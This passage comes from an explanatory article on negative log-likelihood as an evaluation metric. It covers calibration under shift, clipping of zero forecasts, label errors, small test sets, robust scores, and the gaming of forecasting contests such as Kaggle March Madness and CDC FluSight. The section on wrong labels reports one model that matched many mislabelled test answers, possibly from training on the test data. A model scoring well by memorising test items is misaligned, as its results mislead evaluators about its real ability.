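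Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They fitted temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested it on versions corrupted by 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, the recent models' accuracy fell, but their ECE before scaling improved because their low confidence matched their accuracy better. For one of these models, EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. ECE was the main metric, and they report that the findings also held for NLL and the Brier score.

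The older networks were overconfident to begin with and became much more so under shift. For two of them, recalibration still helped on the study's two naturally shifted photo sets, although less on the harder one. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Calibration worsened as accuracy fell in every network design, including the recent ones. They attribute the robustness seen on ImageNet to extensive training on similar pictures, which medical researchers rarely have.

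*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reaches the same general conclusion that recalibration helps on familiar data but does not by itself make a model robust to new conditions. Comparing models after temperature scaling is therefore still a good way to see which one separates familiar cases best. For a model that will be used on shifted data, it makes sense to fix the temperature beforehand and report NLL on that data both with and without it. Fitting a new temperature to the shifted test set would hide the failure that the test is meant to detect.

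### Four metrics in one competition

Because NLL mixes calibration with refinement, many evaluations also report metrics that isolate one or the other. The Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), a summer school contest for doctoral students, scored every entry on ECE, NLL, the Brier score and AUROC. It displayed accuracy but did not include it in the scoring.

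The task was to identify animals in iWildCam, a collection of photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras. There were 57 classes, a few of them common and many rare. Roughly 40% of the public test images came from camera locations absent from the training data. A private test set decided the final ranking, so teams could not tune their models to the public leaderboard.

The organisers chose each metric for a different reason. ECE measures only calibration. NLL and the Brier score reward both calibration and refinement, but the Brier score takes every class into account and has a maximum of 2, so one very bad prediction cannot dominate it as it can NLL. AUROC here measures whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, regardless of the actual confidence values.

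The organisers' baseline model already included temperature scaling, which they warned greatly improves ECE, NLL and the Brier score but leaves AUROC almost unchanged. To improve AUROC, a team had to change how its model ranked predictions by uncertainty.

A Borda count combined the four results. It ranks the teams on each metric, turns the ranks into points and adds them up. In the instructions' made-up example with three teams, Team A has the best AUROC, at 0.88, but the worst ECE, NLL and Brier score, and finishes last with 2 points. Team C comes first or second on every metric and wins with 6 points.

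This total avoids adding quantities on different scales, but it ignores the size of the differences between teams. A team gains as much by beating its nearest rival's NLL by 0.01 as by beating it by 1. Three of the four metrics also respond to calibration, so the total favours calibration over the ability to separate cases. Because the labelled validation set included images from held-out locations, teams could fit their temperature partly to shifted data, which Hekler and colleagues ruled out in their own work.

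Ashukha and colleagues would object to the fourth metric, AUROC. When it measures how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its mistakes, the classification problem differs between models because they make different mistakes. If a model improves by eliminating its most obvious errors, its AUROC may fall because only the subtle ones remain. AUROC is useful for deciding whether a particular model's confidence can guide human review, but it is a doubtful basis for ranking models.

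Other researchers give priority to the proper scores. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, reports log loss and the Brier score as its main results and ECE as a secondary check. The stated reason is to stop a constant, uninformative prediction from looking strong.

### What the average leaves out

NLL is an average over cases, so it does not show which cases the model predicted badly. Suppose a diagnostic model has an NLL of 0.20 for 90% of patients and 1.10 for the other 10%, who belong to a minority group. Its overall NLL is 0.29, the same as that of a model that scores 0.29 for everyone. For the minority group, the first model is much worse than giving every yes-or-no diagnosis a probability of 50%, which would score 0.693. Detecting this requires a separate NLL for each group, and the groups to check have to be chosen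 in advance.

Models are often less well calibrated on difficult cases, and an overall figure can hide this. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models that judge how two sentences relate, using examples that several people had labelled. One model, fine-tuned by training only a small number of added parameters, had an ECE of 0.055 on examples with clear labels and 0.289 on those where people disagreed. Its overall ECE of 0.152 described neither group well. Training all the parameters instead reduced the two errors to 0.013 and 0.045. Each result comes from a single training run.

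The problem is more serious in medicine, because a doctor may act on a single measurement from one patient. In experiments on heart rhythm and blood pressure, Bench and colleagues found that checking calibration within smaller groups of cases revealed behaviour that figures for the whole test set did not. They recommend choosing metrics based on how clinicians will use the model.

NLL also does not show why a model is uncertain. Some uncertainty comes from noise, as when a blurred photograph could show either of two species, and more training data would not remove it. Some comes from ignorance, as when the training data included few examples of a species. Ten networks that each give a diagnosis a probability of 0.5 have the same average prediction as ten networks of which five give it 0.99 and five give it 0.01. In both cases the average prediction has an NLL of 0.693, whether or not the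 diagnosis is correct. Heiss and colleagues compare the first group to several doctors who all say they cannot tell, and the second to doctors who confidently contradict one another.

A single temperature cannot correct these two kinds of uncertainty separately. An ensemble may be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs and underconfident about familiar ones, and raising the temperature reduces the overconfidence but worsens the underconfidence. Heiss and colleagues instead fit two numbers, again by minimising validation NLL: a temperature applied to every network in the ensemble, and a factor that increases or reduces the disagreement between networks. On text classification tasks, this lowered NLL by up to 15% compared with existing methods.

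NLL over a whole dataset can therefore improve when noise and ignorance are better balanced, but for any single patient it depends only on the averaged probability. To judge whether a second opinion or more data might resolve the uncertainty, a doctor would need to see how much the individual networks disagree.

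## What happens with a zero, a wrong label or a small test set?

One very bad score can dominate a model's NLL, and that score may come from a rounding error or a wrong label rather than a bad forecast. Small test sets have the opposite problem, because they may not include the case that would have shown a model to be overconfident.

### Forecasts of zero

A model that gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite NLL, however good its other forecasts are. Some of these zeros come from how the probability is calculated. A forecaster who estimates an event's probability as the fraction of 51 simulations that produce it will report zero whenever none does, whereas Laplace's rule of succession would give 1/53. Rounding can also produce a zero. A two-class network whose logits differ by 40 gives the less likely class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In double precision, the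 more likely class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so a program that subtracts it from 1 gets zero. Computing the log score directly from the logits avoids this and gives the correct penalty of 40 when the less likely class occurs.

Evaluators deal with the remaining zeros by clipping the forecast or capping the penalty. With a limit of 0.001, clipping replaces a forecast of 0 with 0.001 (and a forecast of 1 with 0.999) before scoring it, whatever the outcome. Capping leaves the forecast at 0 but limits the penalty to 6.908, the penalty for a forecast of 0.001. The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.002.

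| Report | Plain log score | Capped penalty | Clipped forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (honest) | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0138 | 0.0148 |

Capping the loss is improper because a report of 0 gets a loss of 0 when the event does not happen and only 6.908 when it does. Anyone who believes the probability is below about 0.0027 therefore expects a better score from reporting 0 than from reporting that belief. Clipping removes this advantage by scoring a report of 0 as 0.001, even when the event does not happen.

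Clipping a yes-or-no forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 keeps the scoring rule proper, because an honest forecast always becomes the number in that range with the best expected score. But like the bounded log loss in the breast cancer study, the rule is no longer strictly proper, since all forecasts below 0.001 score the same.

With several classes, clipping can accidentally become capping the penalty. The log score depends only on the probability given to the true class, so raising that probability to the floor without lowering the others just limits the penalty. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that their log score with a floor is not exactly proper for this reason, and give a counterexample with a floor of 0.001. The Technical University of Denmark told teams in its competition to clip and then renormalise by dividing all the probabilities by their new total. If an evaluator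 clips and renormalises this way, a tiny incentive to misreport remains. Holding the raised classes at the floor and scaling down only the others removes it.

#### How much the floor matters

The *log_loss* function in scikit-learn clips forecasts at the machine precision of their number format, roughly the smallest relative difference the format can represent. The default floor was 10⁻¹⁵ until version 1.2, and version 1.3 deprecated the option to choose a floor, according to an earlier version of the documentation, *sklearn.metrics.log loss*.

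*The Evil Loss* (2020), a discussion on the data science competition site Zindi, opens with a classifier that gives a probability of 0 or 1 in each of 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 97 of them. Its NLL was 1.03, worse than the 0.69 from forecasting 50% every time. The table shows what the current defaults would give for the same forecasts.

| Number format | Floor | Penalty for a zero | NLL of the classifier |
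|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.0 | 1.08 |
| Single precision | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.9 | 0.48 |
| Half precision | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 0.21 |

The classifier's forecasts are identical in all three formats, but they score worse than a constant 50% forecast in double precision and better in the other two. Someone in the discussion pointed out that clipping the forecasts to between 0.05 and 0.95 would lower the NLL to 0.14. One participant's team capped its forecasts at 0.18 in an insurance competition and rose from below tenth place to third, presumably because its higher forecasts had been far too confident.

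Researchers also choose their own floors. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) clip probabilities at 10⁻⁶, which limits the penalty for any one case to 13.8. If a model makes any forecasts near zero, its NLL therefore means little unless the floor is reported too. It is best to fix the floor before seeing results, use it for every model, and report how many cases reached it. If the models rank differently under two reasonable floors, the ranking depends on how the forecasts near zero were clipped.

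### Wrong labels

Suppose 1% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, and two models both favour the true class in every case, one with a probability of 0.999999 and the other with 0.99. On each mislabelled case, the first model's loss is 13.8 and the second's is 4.6. Averaged over the whole test set, the first has an NLL of 0.138 and the second 0.056, so the first scores much worse even though it always gives the true class a higher probability.

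NLL is still strictly proper here, but for the recorded label rather than the true one. The best forecast is now 0.99, because the recorded label matches the truth 99% of the time. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the confident model would average 0.691, almost the same score as always forecasting 50%.

Wrong labels can also give a less accurate model a lower (better) NLL. Suppose a third model always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 but is wrong in 0.5% of cases. With perfect labels, its NLL would be 0.033, against about 0.000001 for the confident model. With 1% of labels wrong at random, its NLL would be 0.079, against 0.138 for the confident model.

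#### How common wrong labels are

A label error rate of 1% is low for a well-known test set. A 2021 study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, cited in *BigO(Bench)* (2025), estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten such sets, including 6% for the ImageNet validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in that set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and put the error rate at about 12%, including the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They estimate that the rate is even higher in six test sets derived from ImageNet.

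Tests for language models also contain errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen older tests on which models already scored highly. They found errors in about 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On most of the fifteen tests, bad questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

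Difficult questions are also harder to check. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the repairs were to the question or the worked solution, so these figures do not give the share of wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked more closely at 99 of the physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

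#### Accuracy rankings are sturdier

Wrong labels often leave accuracy rankings almost unchanged. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model audited the answers to 612 questions from a medical test. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two or three percentage points, and only two models, which had been tied, changed order. Northcutt and colleagues likewise found that correcting the labels of the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets did not affect the rankings.

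These results offer little reassurance about NLL. A wrong label counts as one mistake in accuracy for every model that predicts the right answer, but the log score penalty depends on the model's confidence. The strongest models make the fewest real mistakes and are often the most confident, so wrong labels can account for most of their NLL.

Even accuracy comparisons can be unfair when some models have learned the quirks of the labels. In the ImageNet study, new labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, by 5.1 points, but raised the accuracy of EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, by only 0.05. Part of the increase came from accepting any of several objects in an image as correct. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar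 models. They think the model may have seen the test data in training or been tuned too closely to the test. A model that had memorised wrong labels would get an excellent NLL on the cases where it should do badly.

#### Finding and allowing for them

The cases with the worst log scores are a good place to look for wrong labels, especially when several strong models confidently prefer the same other answer. Land and Bikel built a statistical test on this idea. For each question, they fitted one curve in which stronger models are more likely to match the recorded answer and another in which they are less likely to. A label is suspicious if the second curve fits better. They applied the test to 114 models and seven test sets. Another language model, given several strong models' opinions, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. The test could still flag a correct label on a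 very hard question if the strong models share a misconception.

Checking only the cases that models get wrong also biases the results, because corrections can then only improve the models' scores. *From Small to Large* reduced this risk by mixing in 60 random questions that every model had answered correctly and by hiding the models' answers from the auditor.

If nobody can correct the labels but their error rate e is roughly known, one can build it into the score. For two classes, let q be the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The adjusted score is

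−ln[ (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing that label after allowing for errors, so reporting one's actual probabilities for the true class still gives the best expected score. With e = 1%, the penalty cannot exceed 4.605. The model that assigned 0.999999 now scores 0.056 and the one that assigned 0.99 scores 0.059, which puts them in the right order. This correction assumes that label errors are random, but in practice they are more common in difficult cases. On the ImageNet images whose old and new labels disagreed, the models tested by Volkov and colleagues matched the new labels only 29% to 46% of the time.

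### Too few cases

Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each of 1,000 independent test cases. The chance that it never occurs in the test set is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it never occurs, the correct forecast of 1 in 1,000 has an average NLL of 0.001, a forecast of 1 in 1,000,000 has an average NLL of 0.000001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score of 0. A single occurrence reverses the order of the first two forecasts, which then score 0.0079 and 0.0138.

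The usual margin of error doesn't show when a test set is too small to include a rare hazard. The standard error of an NLL is the standard deviation of the individual log scores divided by the square root of the number of cases. If the hazard never occurs in the 1,000 test cases, all the scores are the same and the standard error is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same failure for accuracy, where the margin of error is zero if a model gets every question right, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With no hazards in 1,000 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the hazard's probability runs from 0 to 0.38%, so the data are consistent with a risk nearly four times the true one.

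A test set needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including this hazard at least once. A developer can also collect hazardous cases deliberately and use weights to restore their natural frequency. For example, if a test set contains every recorded hazard but only a random 1% of the ordinary cases, each ordinary case should count 100 times. Without the weights, forecasts that greatly exaggerate the risk would score better than accurate ones.

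#### Comparing two models on the same cases

The margin of error for a comparison of two models should be calculated from the difference between their log scores in each case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired analysis because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Subtracting the scores case by case cancels some of this shared variation.

In the earlier comparison, the overconfident classifier A had an NLL 0.021 higher than classifier B's, although it made half as many mistakes. Suppose B misclassifies every case that A does. The standard deviation of the paired differences is then 1.16, compared with 1.64 if each model had its own test set. With 200 shared cases, the 95% margin of error is 0.16, almost eight times the NLL difference. Shrinking the margin to the size of that difference would take about 11,000 shared cases, or about 23,000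 per model with separate test sets.

The standard error needs a further correction when test cases are related. Ten recordings from one patient contain less information than single recordings from ten patients, so the analysis should treat each patient as a cluster. Miller found that treating each passage as a cluster tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

#### What the bootstrap can and cannot do

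A bootstrap interval does not assume that the average follows a bell curve. To compute one, we draw a sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, recalculate the difference in NLL, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each sample must use the same cases for both models to keep the comparison paired, and it should include whole clusters if the test cases are clustered.

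Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that both bootstrap and ordinary intervals were too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, ordinary 95% intervals for accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is likely to be worse for NLL, since a few log scores can be far larger than the rest.

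The bootstrap can at least show that a result depends on one case. If the hazard appears once in 1,000 cases, about 37% of bootstrap samples will leave it out, and the reckless forecast will score better in all of those. But if the original test set has no hazards, the bootstrap samples won't have any either.

It helps to list the worst ten or twenty cases for each model, with their share of the total penalty, and to repeat the comparison without the single worst case. Unlike a confidence interval, the list shows whether the large penalties come from clipped zeros, wrong labels or confident mistakes.

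### What robust scores give up

A simpler response is to make the average less sensitive to extreme scores, for example with a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the worst ones. If 1% of labels are wrong and the models are otherwise right, discarding the worst 1% of scores removes nearly all of the wrong labels' effect on the average. But in the example of the 1 in 1,000 hazard, it would also discard the score for the hazard almost every time it occurred, and a forecast of zero would get a perfect score. A trimmed mean is therefore improper, and it leaves out the mistakes that matter most for safety.

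Bounded proper scores limit the damage without discarding cases. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that a score can be robust to outliers only if it is bounded, which rules out the log score. Raghu and colleagues use the same flexible family of weights as Buja and colleagues, in which a threshold c has a weight of

c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1)

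Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to scale, and letting both approach 0 gives the log score. At α = β = ½, the score lies between the two and its penalty cannot exceed 1.571.

The table compares four scores in two situations. In the first, 1% of labels are wrong, and a model that always identifies the correct answer assigns it a probability of 0.999999 instead of 0.99. In the second, the labels are correct, and a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 to a hazard whose true probability is 1 in 1,000. Each percentage is the resulting increase in the expected penalty.

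| Score | Largest penalty | Wrong labels | Understated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | unlimited | 147% | 75% |
| Log score, forecasts clipped at 0.001 and 0.999 | 6.908 | 25% | 0% |
| Score with α = β = ½ | 1.571 | 9% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

The scores that best withstand wrong labels are poor at detecting forecasts that understate a hazard. In both situations, the score depends only on the very low probability given to the recorded outcome, so it cannot penalize the reckless forecast heavily and the mislabelled case lightly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, which has little effect on bounded scores.

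Robust scores can also need more data. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) notes that replacing the log score typically sacrifices some statistical efficiency, so it takes more cases to reach the same precision when the model is correct. *Robust confidence distributions from proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Tsallis score, another robust alternative, has a parameter that controls the trade-off between robustness and efficiency.

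The Brier score is probably safer for ranking models when the test set has many doubtful labels and no rare hazards. When people base precautions on tiny probabilities, it makes more sense to keep the log score and check the labels of the worst-scoring cases.

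## Can the metric be gamed?

Honest reporting gives the best expected NLL, but a contest or evaluation that uses NLL can still be gamed. It may pay only the winner, alter the formula, let forecasters choose their questions, or test a model on cases it has already seen. Any of these can reward a forecaster for something other than honest and accurate probabilities.

### Prizes for first place

When a contest pays only the winner, the forecast most likely to win can differ from the one with the best expected score. In a large field, winning usually takes an unusually good score, and riskier forecasts produce both unusually good and unusually bad scores more often.

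Suppose a contestant needs an NLL of 0.45 or lower to win. Their honest forecasts would score 0.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so a winning score is 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is 0.6%. Bolder forecasts might score 0.57 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06. That average is worse, but a winning score is only two standard deviations away, so the chance of winning rises to 2.3%.

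In 2014 Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, began a contest to forecast the US college basketball tournament. Contestants gave a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and Kaggle ranked them by their average log score over the 63 games played. The first contest drew 433 entries. Its winners later simulated the tournament 10,000 times and found that an entry containing the true probability for every game would have come first only 12% to 16% of the time.

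They also estimated that declaring one first-round upset certain would have raised their chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. If the favourite had won, this entry would have received an infinite penalty, or a huge one after clipping, and could not have won a prize, but it would probably not have won without the gamble either. If the upset had a 20% chance, for example, a 1 in 15 chance overall would mean winning a third of the time when the upset happened.

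The gain from a successful gamble can be large compared with the gaps between the top entries. When Mercer University beat Duke that year, a typical entry took a penalty of about 3, while an entry that had called the upset certain took none. Averaged over 63 games, that is a difference of 0.048 in the final score. The winning entry scored 0.530, and 0.541 would have been enough for fourth place. One contestant submitted the same forecasts under several names, marking a different upset as certain in each. He finished ahead of the eventual winners before Kaggle disqualified him.

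Kaggle allowed two entries per contestant, so there was a legal way to use this trick. In later years the 2014 winners submitted two sets of forecasts that were identical except for the final. One gave the finalist from the left half of the draw a probability of 1, and the other did the same for the finalist from the right half, so one entry was sure to get a perfect score on that game. They estimated that this roughly doubled their chances of winning the contest.

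The 2017 winner accounted for his rivals' entries more thoroughly. In an interview reposted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he said he simulated the games and the other contestants' entries 10,000 times to find the best pair of entries to submit. He estimated his chance of a top-five finish at 15% with his plain forecasts and 25% with the optimised pair.

#### Standing out from the crowd

Exaggeration helps an entry win a prize only if it makes the entry different from the others. *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, by a contestant in the 2016 contest, tested this with simulations. In one, 900 imaginary contestants knew the true odds and added different amounts of random noise to them. The most accurate entries had the best average rank, but the 88 most accurate won no money in 700 simulated tournaments.

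In another simulation, the 900 contestants pushed the true odds towards 0 or 1 by different amounts. This time the honest contestant won the most money, averaging $5,057 when first prize was $10,000, which suggests a win in about half the tournaments. This is probably because all the other contestants' forecasts were more extreme. Whenever the favourites did a little worse than expected, the honest contestant won outright. When they did better, the prize went to whoever had exaggerated by the right amount, so the winner varied between tournaments.

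### The move to the Brier score

The contest still used log loss when Google Cloud and the NCAA backed it with $100,000 in prizes, as Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced. In 2018, one of the 2014 winners argued that the scoring should change because it rewarded luck and contrarian picks over accuracy. He preferred to have contestants predict the margin of victory and their uncertainty about it.

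Kaggle had switched to the Brier score by 2023, according to a contestant's account in *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023*, and the 2026 contest also uses it, according to the *Kaggle Submission Guide*. Kaggle's reason for switching is unclear. Complaints about gambling may have contributed, but the Brier score does not remove the incentive to gamble.

Under the Brier score, forecasting an upset as certain when its probability is 5% improves a 63-game average by 0.014 if the upset happens and worsens it by 0.016 if it does not. To compare this with log loss, we can divide each change by the standard deviation of an honest forecaster's score, assuming every favourite has a 75% chance of winning. A successful gamble then gains 0.8 standard deviations under log loss and 0.5 under the Brier score. A failed one ends any chance of winning under log loss but loses only 0.6 standard deviations under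 the Brier score. Switching to the Brier score therefore reduces the reward for long shots but also lets a contestant recover from a failed one. The 2023 contestant still overrode some of the model's forecasts by hand to make them more extreme.

### Why a leader may hedge

In a forecasting competition that uses the quadratic score, and therefore in one that uses the Brier score, the best forecaster may improve their chance of winning by moving their reports towards 50%, however many questions there are. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Their result contradicts organisers' common assumption that contestants will report honestly if there are enough questions.

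The same thing can happen with the log score. Suppose two forecasters compete on 100 independent yes-or-no questions. One knows which answer to each question has a 70% chance of being right. The other knows nothing and reports 50% every time, which guarantees an average NLL of 0.693. The table compares two strategies for the informed forecaster.

| Probability reported for the likelier answer | Expected NLL | Most surprises they can survive | Chance of losing |
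|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.611 | 39 | 2.1% |
| 60% (hedged) | 0.632 | 44 | 0.1% |

Hedging reduces the expected lead but makes the score steadier. Monroe and colleagues compare it to a basketball team running down the clock when it is ahead.

The proof treats the outcomes, written as a list of zeros and ones, and each forecaster's reports as points in space. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster whose point is closest to the outcomes wins. As in the example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing. If everyone reports close to what they believe, the informed forecaster can move halfway towards the others' 50%. The new point wins in every case where the old one would have won, and in some where the old one would have lost. For example, with at least 32 questions that are each 90% predictable, reporting 70% is better than any set of reports within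 a typical distance of 0.04 from the true probabilities.

By this theorem, hedging helps, but the benefit can be negligible. If the contest in the table had 1,000 questions, the honest forecaster would lose less than once in a billion contests and would have almost no reason to hedge. The harm to an organiser who wants accurate probabilities does not shrink in the same way, because a leader who hedges still misstates every probability.

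When a contest has very few questions, even the best-informed contestant has an incentive to exaggerate their confidence. Monroe and colleagues work out the case of one question and two contestants. The informed contestant reports the likelier answer as certain, and the uninformed one picks 0 or 1 at random.

Monroe and colleagues also identify conditions under which two contestants will stay roughly honest. Each must be unsure what the other will report, the outcomes must be uncertain enough for luck to matter, and neither can expect to be far ahead. A small improvement in score then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes, so a contestant who maximises their score nearly maximises their chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues think these conditions are plausible for geopolitical forecasting contests with a moderate number of questions. The conditions are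 less plausible when hundreds of contestants compete for a few prizes, as on Kaggle.

### Contests that reward honesty

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone according to their score, as Palfrey and Wang did with their students. If the organiser wants a single winner, a lottery can achieve the same thing. Let Sᵢ be one minus contestant i's average Brier score, so that it lies between 0 and 1 and higher is better. With n contestants, the organiser draws the winner at random and gives contestant i a chance of

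(1/n) × (1 + Sᵢ − the average S of the other contestants)

The contestants' chances of winning always add up to 1. Each contestant's chance increases linearly with their own score, so honest reporting maximizes both their expected score and their chance of winning. The log score would need a limit here, because a large enough penalty would make a contestant's chance negative.

The drawback is that skill barely affects the chance of winning. Three contestants with average Brier scores of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 would have chances of 35.8%, 33.3% and 30.8%, so they have little reason to work hard. Monroe and colleagues mention two designs that address dishonest reporting, though organisers rarely use either. Event Lotteries Forecasting holds a separate lottery for each question and awards the prize to whoever wins the most of them, so skill counts for more as the number of questions grows. Follow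 the Regularized Leader draws a single winner and makes the odds depend more steeply on the total score, but it is only approximately truthful.

Changing how the prize works may not remove the incentive to game the metric if people also care about prestige, because a public leaderboard has a first place even without prize money.

### The influenza contest that credited near misses

An organiser can also create an incentive to misreport by altering the log score, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did in FluSight, its influenza forecasting contest. Teams divided their probability among bins, which were possible peak weeks for some questions and levels of influenza-like illness, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, for others. The contest gave credit for probability in neighbouring bins as well as in the correct one.

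In the 2015–16 season, FluSight scored forecasts by the logarithm of the total probability in the correct bin and the bins just above and below it, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. Later versions of this "multibin" score counted five bins on either side for illness levels and one week on either side for timing. The organisers used it because a forecast that is wrong by one week may be nearly as useful as a correct one, and because the CDC sometimes revises its illness figures after publishing them, which can move the outcome into the next bin.

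Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that the score used in the FluSight influenza forecasting competitions rewards false certainty. For peak week, the score is the logarithm of the total probability that a forecast gave to the correct week and the weeks immediately before and after it. FluSight left out the minus sign, so higher was better in its own figures, but the scores below include it, so lower is better. Suppose a team believes the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. If it reports a probability of one third for each week, its expected score is about 0.27. If it puts all the probability on week 4 instead, it scores 0, the best possible score, whichever of the three weeks is the peak.

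| Peak week | Belief | Penalty for the honest report | Penalty for reporting week 4 as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.270 | 0 |

The certain forecast scores at least as well whatever happens, because weeks 3 and 5 are both neighbours of week 4. To get the best score, the team should therefore claim a certainty it does not have.

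A team can even get its lowest expected penalty by reporting zero probability for the outcome it thinks most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, a team believes week 2 has a probability of 60% and spreads the rest over weeks 3 to 6. Its best report puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2, which lowers the expected penalty from 0.417 to 0.256.

The proof that the log score is proper requires the probabilities credited to the possible outcomes to sum to at most 1. The multibin score with one neighbour on each side counts each bin's probability towards three outcomes, so the total is 3. Bracher shows that this is equivalent to blurring the forecast by averaging each bin with its neighbours, then applying the ordinary log score. A team does best when the blurred forecast matches its beliefs, so it has an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than those beliefs. Wide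 bins would not cause this problem if they did not overlap.

#### Reworking real forecasts

Bracher then took the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016–17 season. He treated each forecast as the team's true belief and calculated the report with the best expected multibin score under that belief. The reworked forecasts used no new information about influenza, yet they scored better on all seven of the contest's questions.

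| Question | Original penalty | Reworked penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illness level one week ahead | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Week the season starts | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Peak week | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Illness level at the peak | 0.62 | 0.59 |

For the one-week-ahead question, reworking the forecasts raised the score in FluSight's convention from −0.30 to −0.19, and the typical probability within the accepted range from 74% to 83%. The reworked forecasts consisted of spikes separated by gaps, which Bracher thought would be of little use to health officials.

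He strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. But teams often tune their models to do well on the contest's metric, and a model tuned this way could learn to exaggerate without its developers noticing. Some teams guarded against this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* used the ordinary log score to decide how to combine its models, partly because that score is proper.

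#### The reply and the later scores

Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used the multibin score in a large comparison of FluSight models, published a reply to Bracher about the usefulness of different scores in public health. They had acknowledged in their earlier paper that the score was improper, but valued it as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance". They and Bracher therefore disagreed about whether to use a score that officials can easily interpret if it gives forecasters an incentive to report something other than what they believe. Bracher proposed ranking forecasts by a proper score and reporting more intuitive measures beside it.

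From the 2019–20 season, the CDC counted only the probability assigned to the correct bin. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021) attributes this change to Bracher's letter and the reply. The contest still limited the penalty for any one forecast to 10, as *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes.

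Bracher, Ray, Reich and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this limit makes the score improper again. The remaining incentive to misreport is very small, since a team would gain by reporting zero only for outcomes it considered less likely than about 1 in 8,000.

After a year without a contest, FluSight turned to forecasts of hospital admissions. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, evaluate the seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25 with the weighted interval score. Teams submit ranges instead of bins, such as a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the number of admissions. For a range from l to u with a stated chance of 1 − α, the penalty is

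(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome misses the range

For example, a 90% range of 100 to 200 admissions has a penalty of 100 if it contains the outcome and 300 if the outcome is 210. The full score is a weighted average of the penalties for several ranges and the error of the team's middle estimate. This score is proper, and it gives credit for near misses, which was the purpose of the neighbouring bins.

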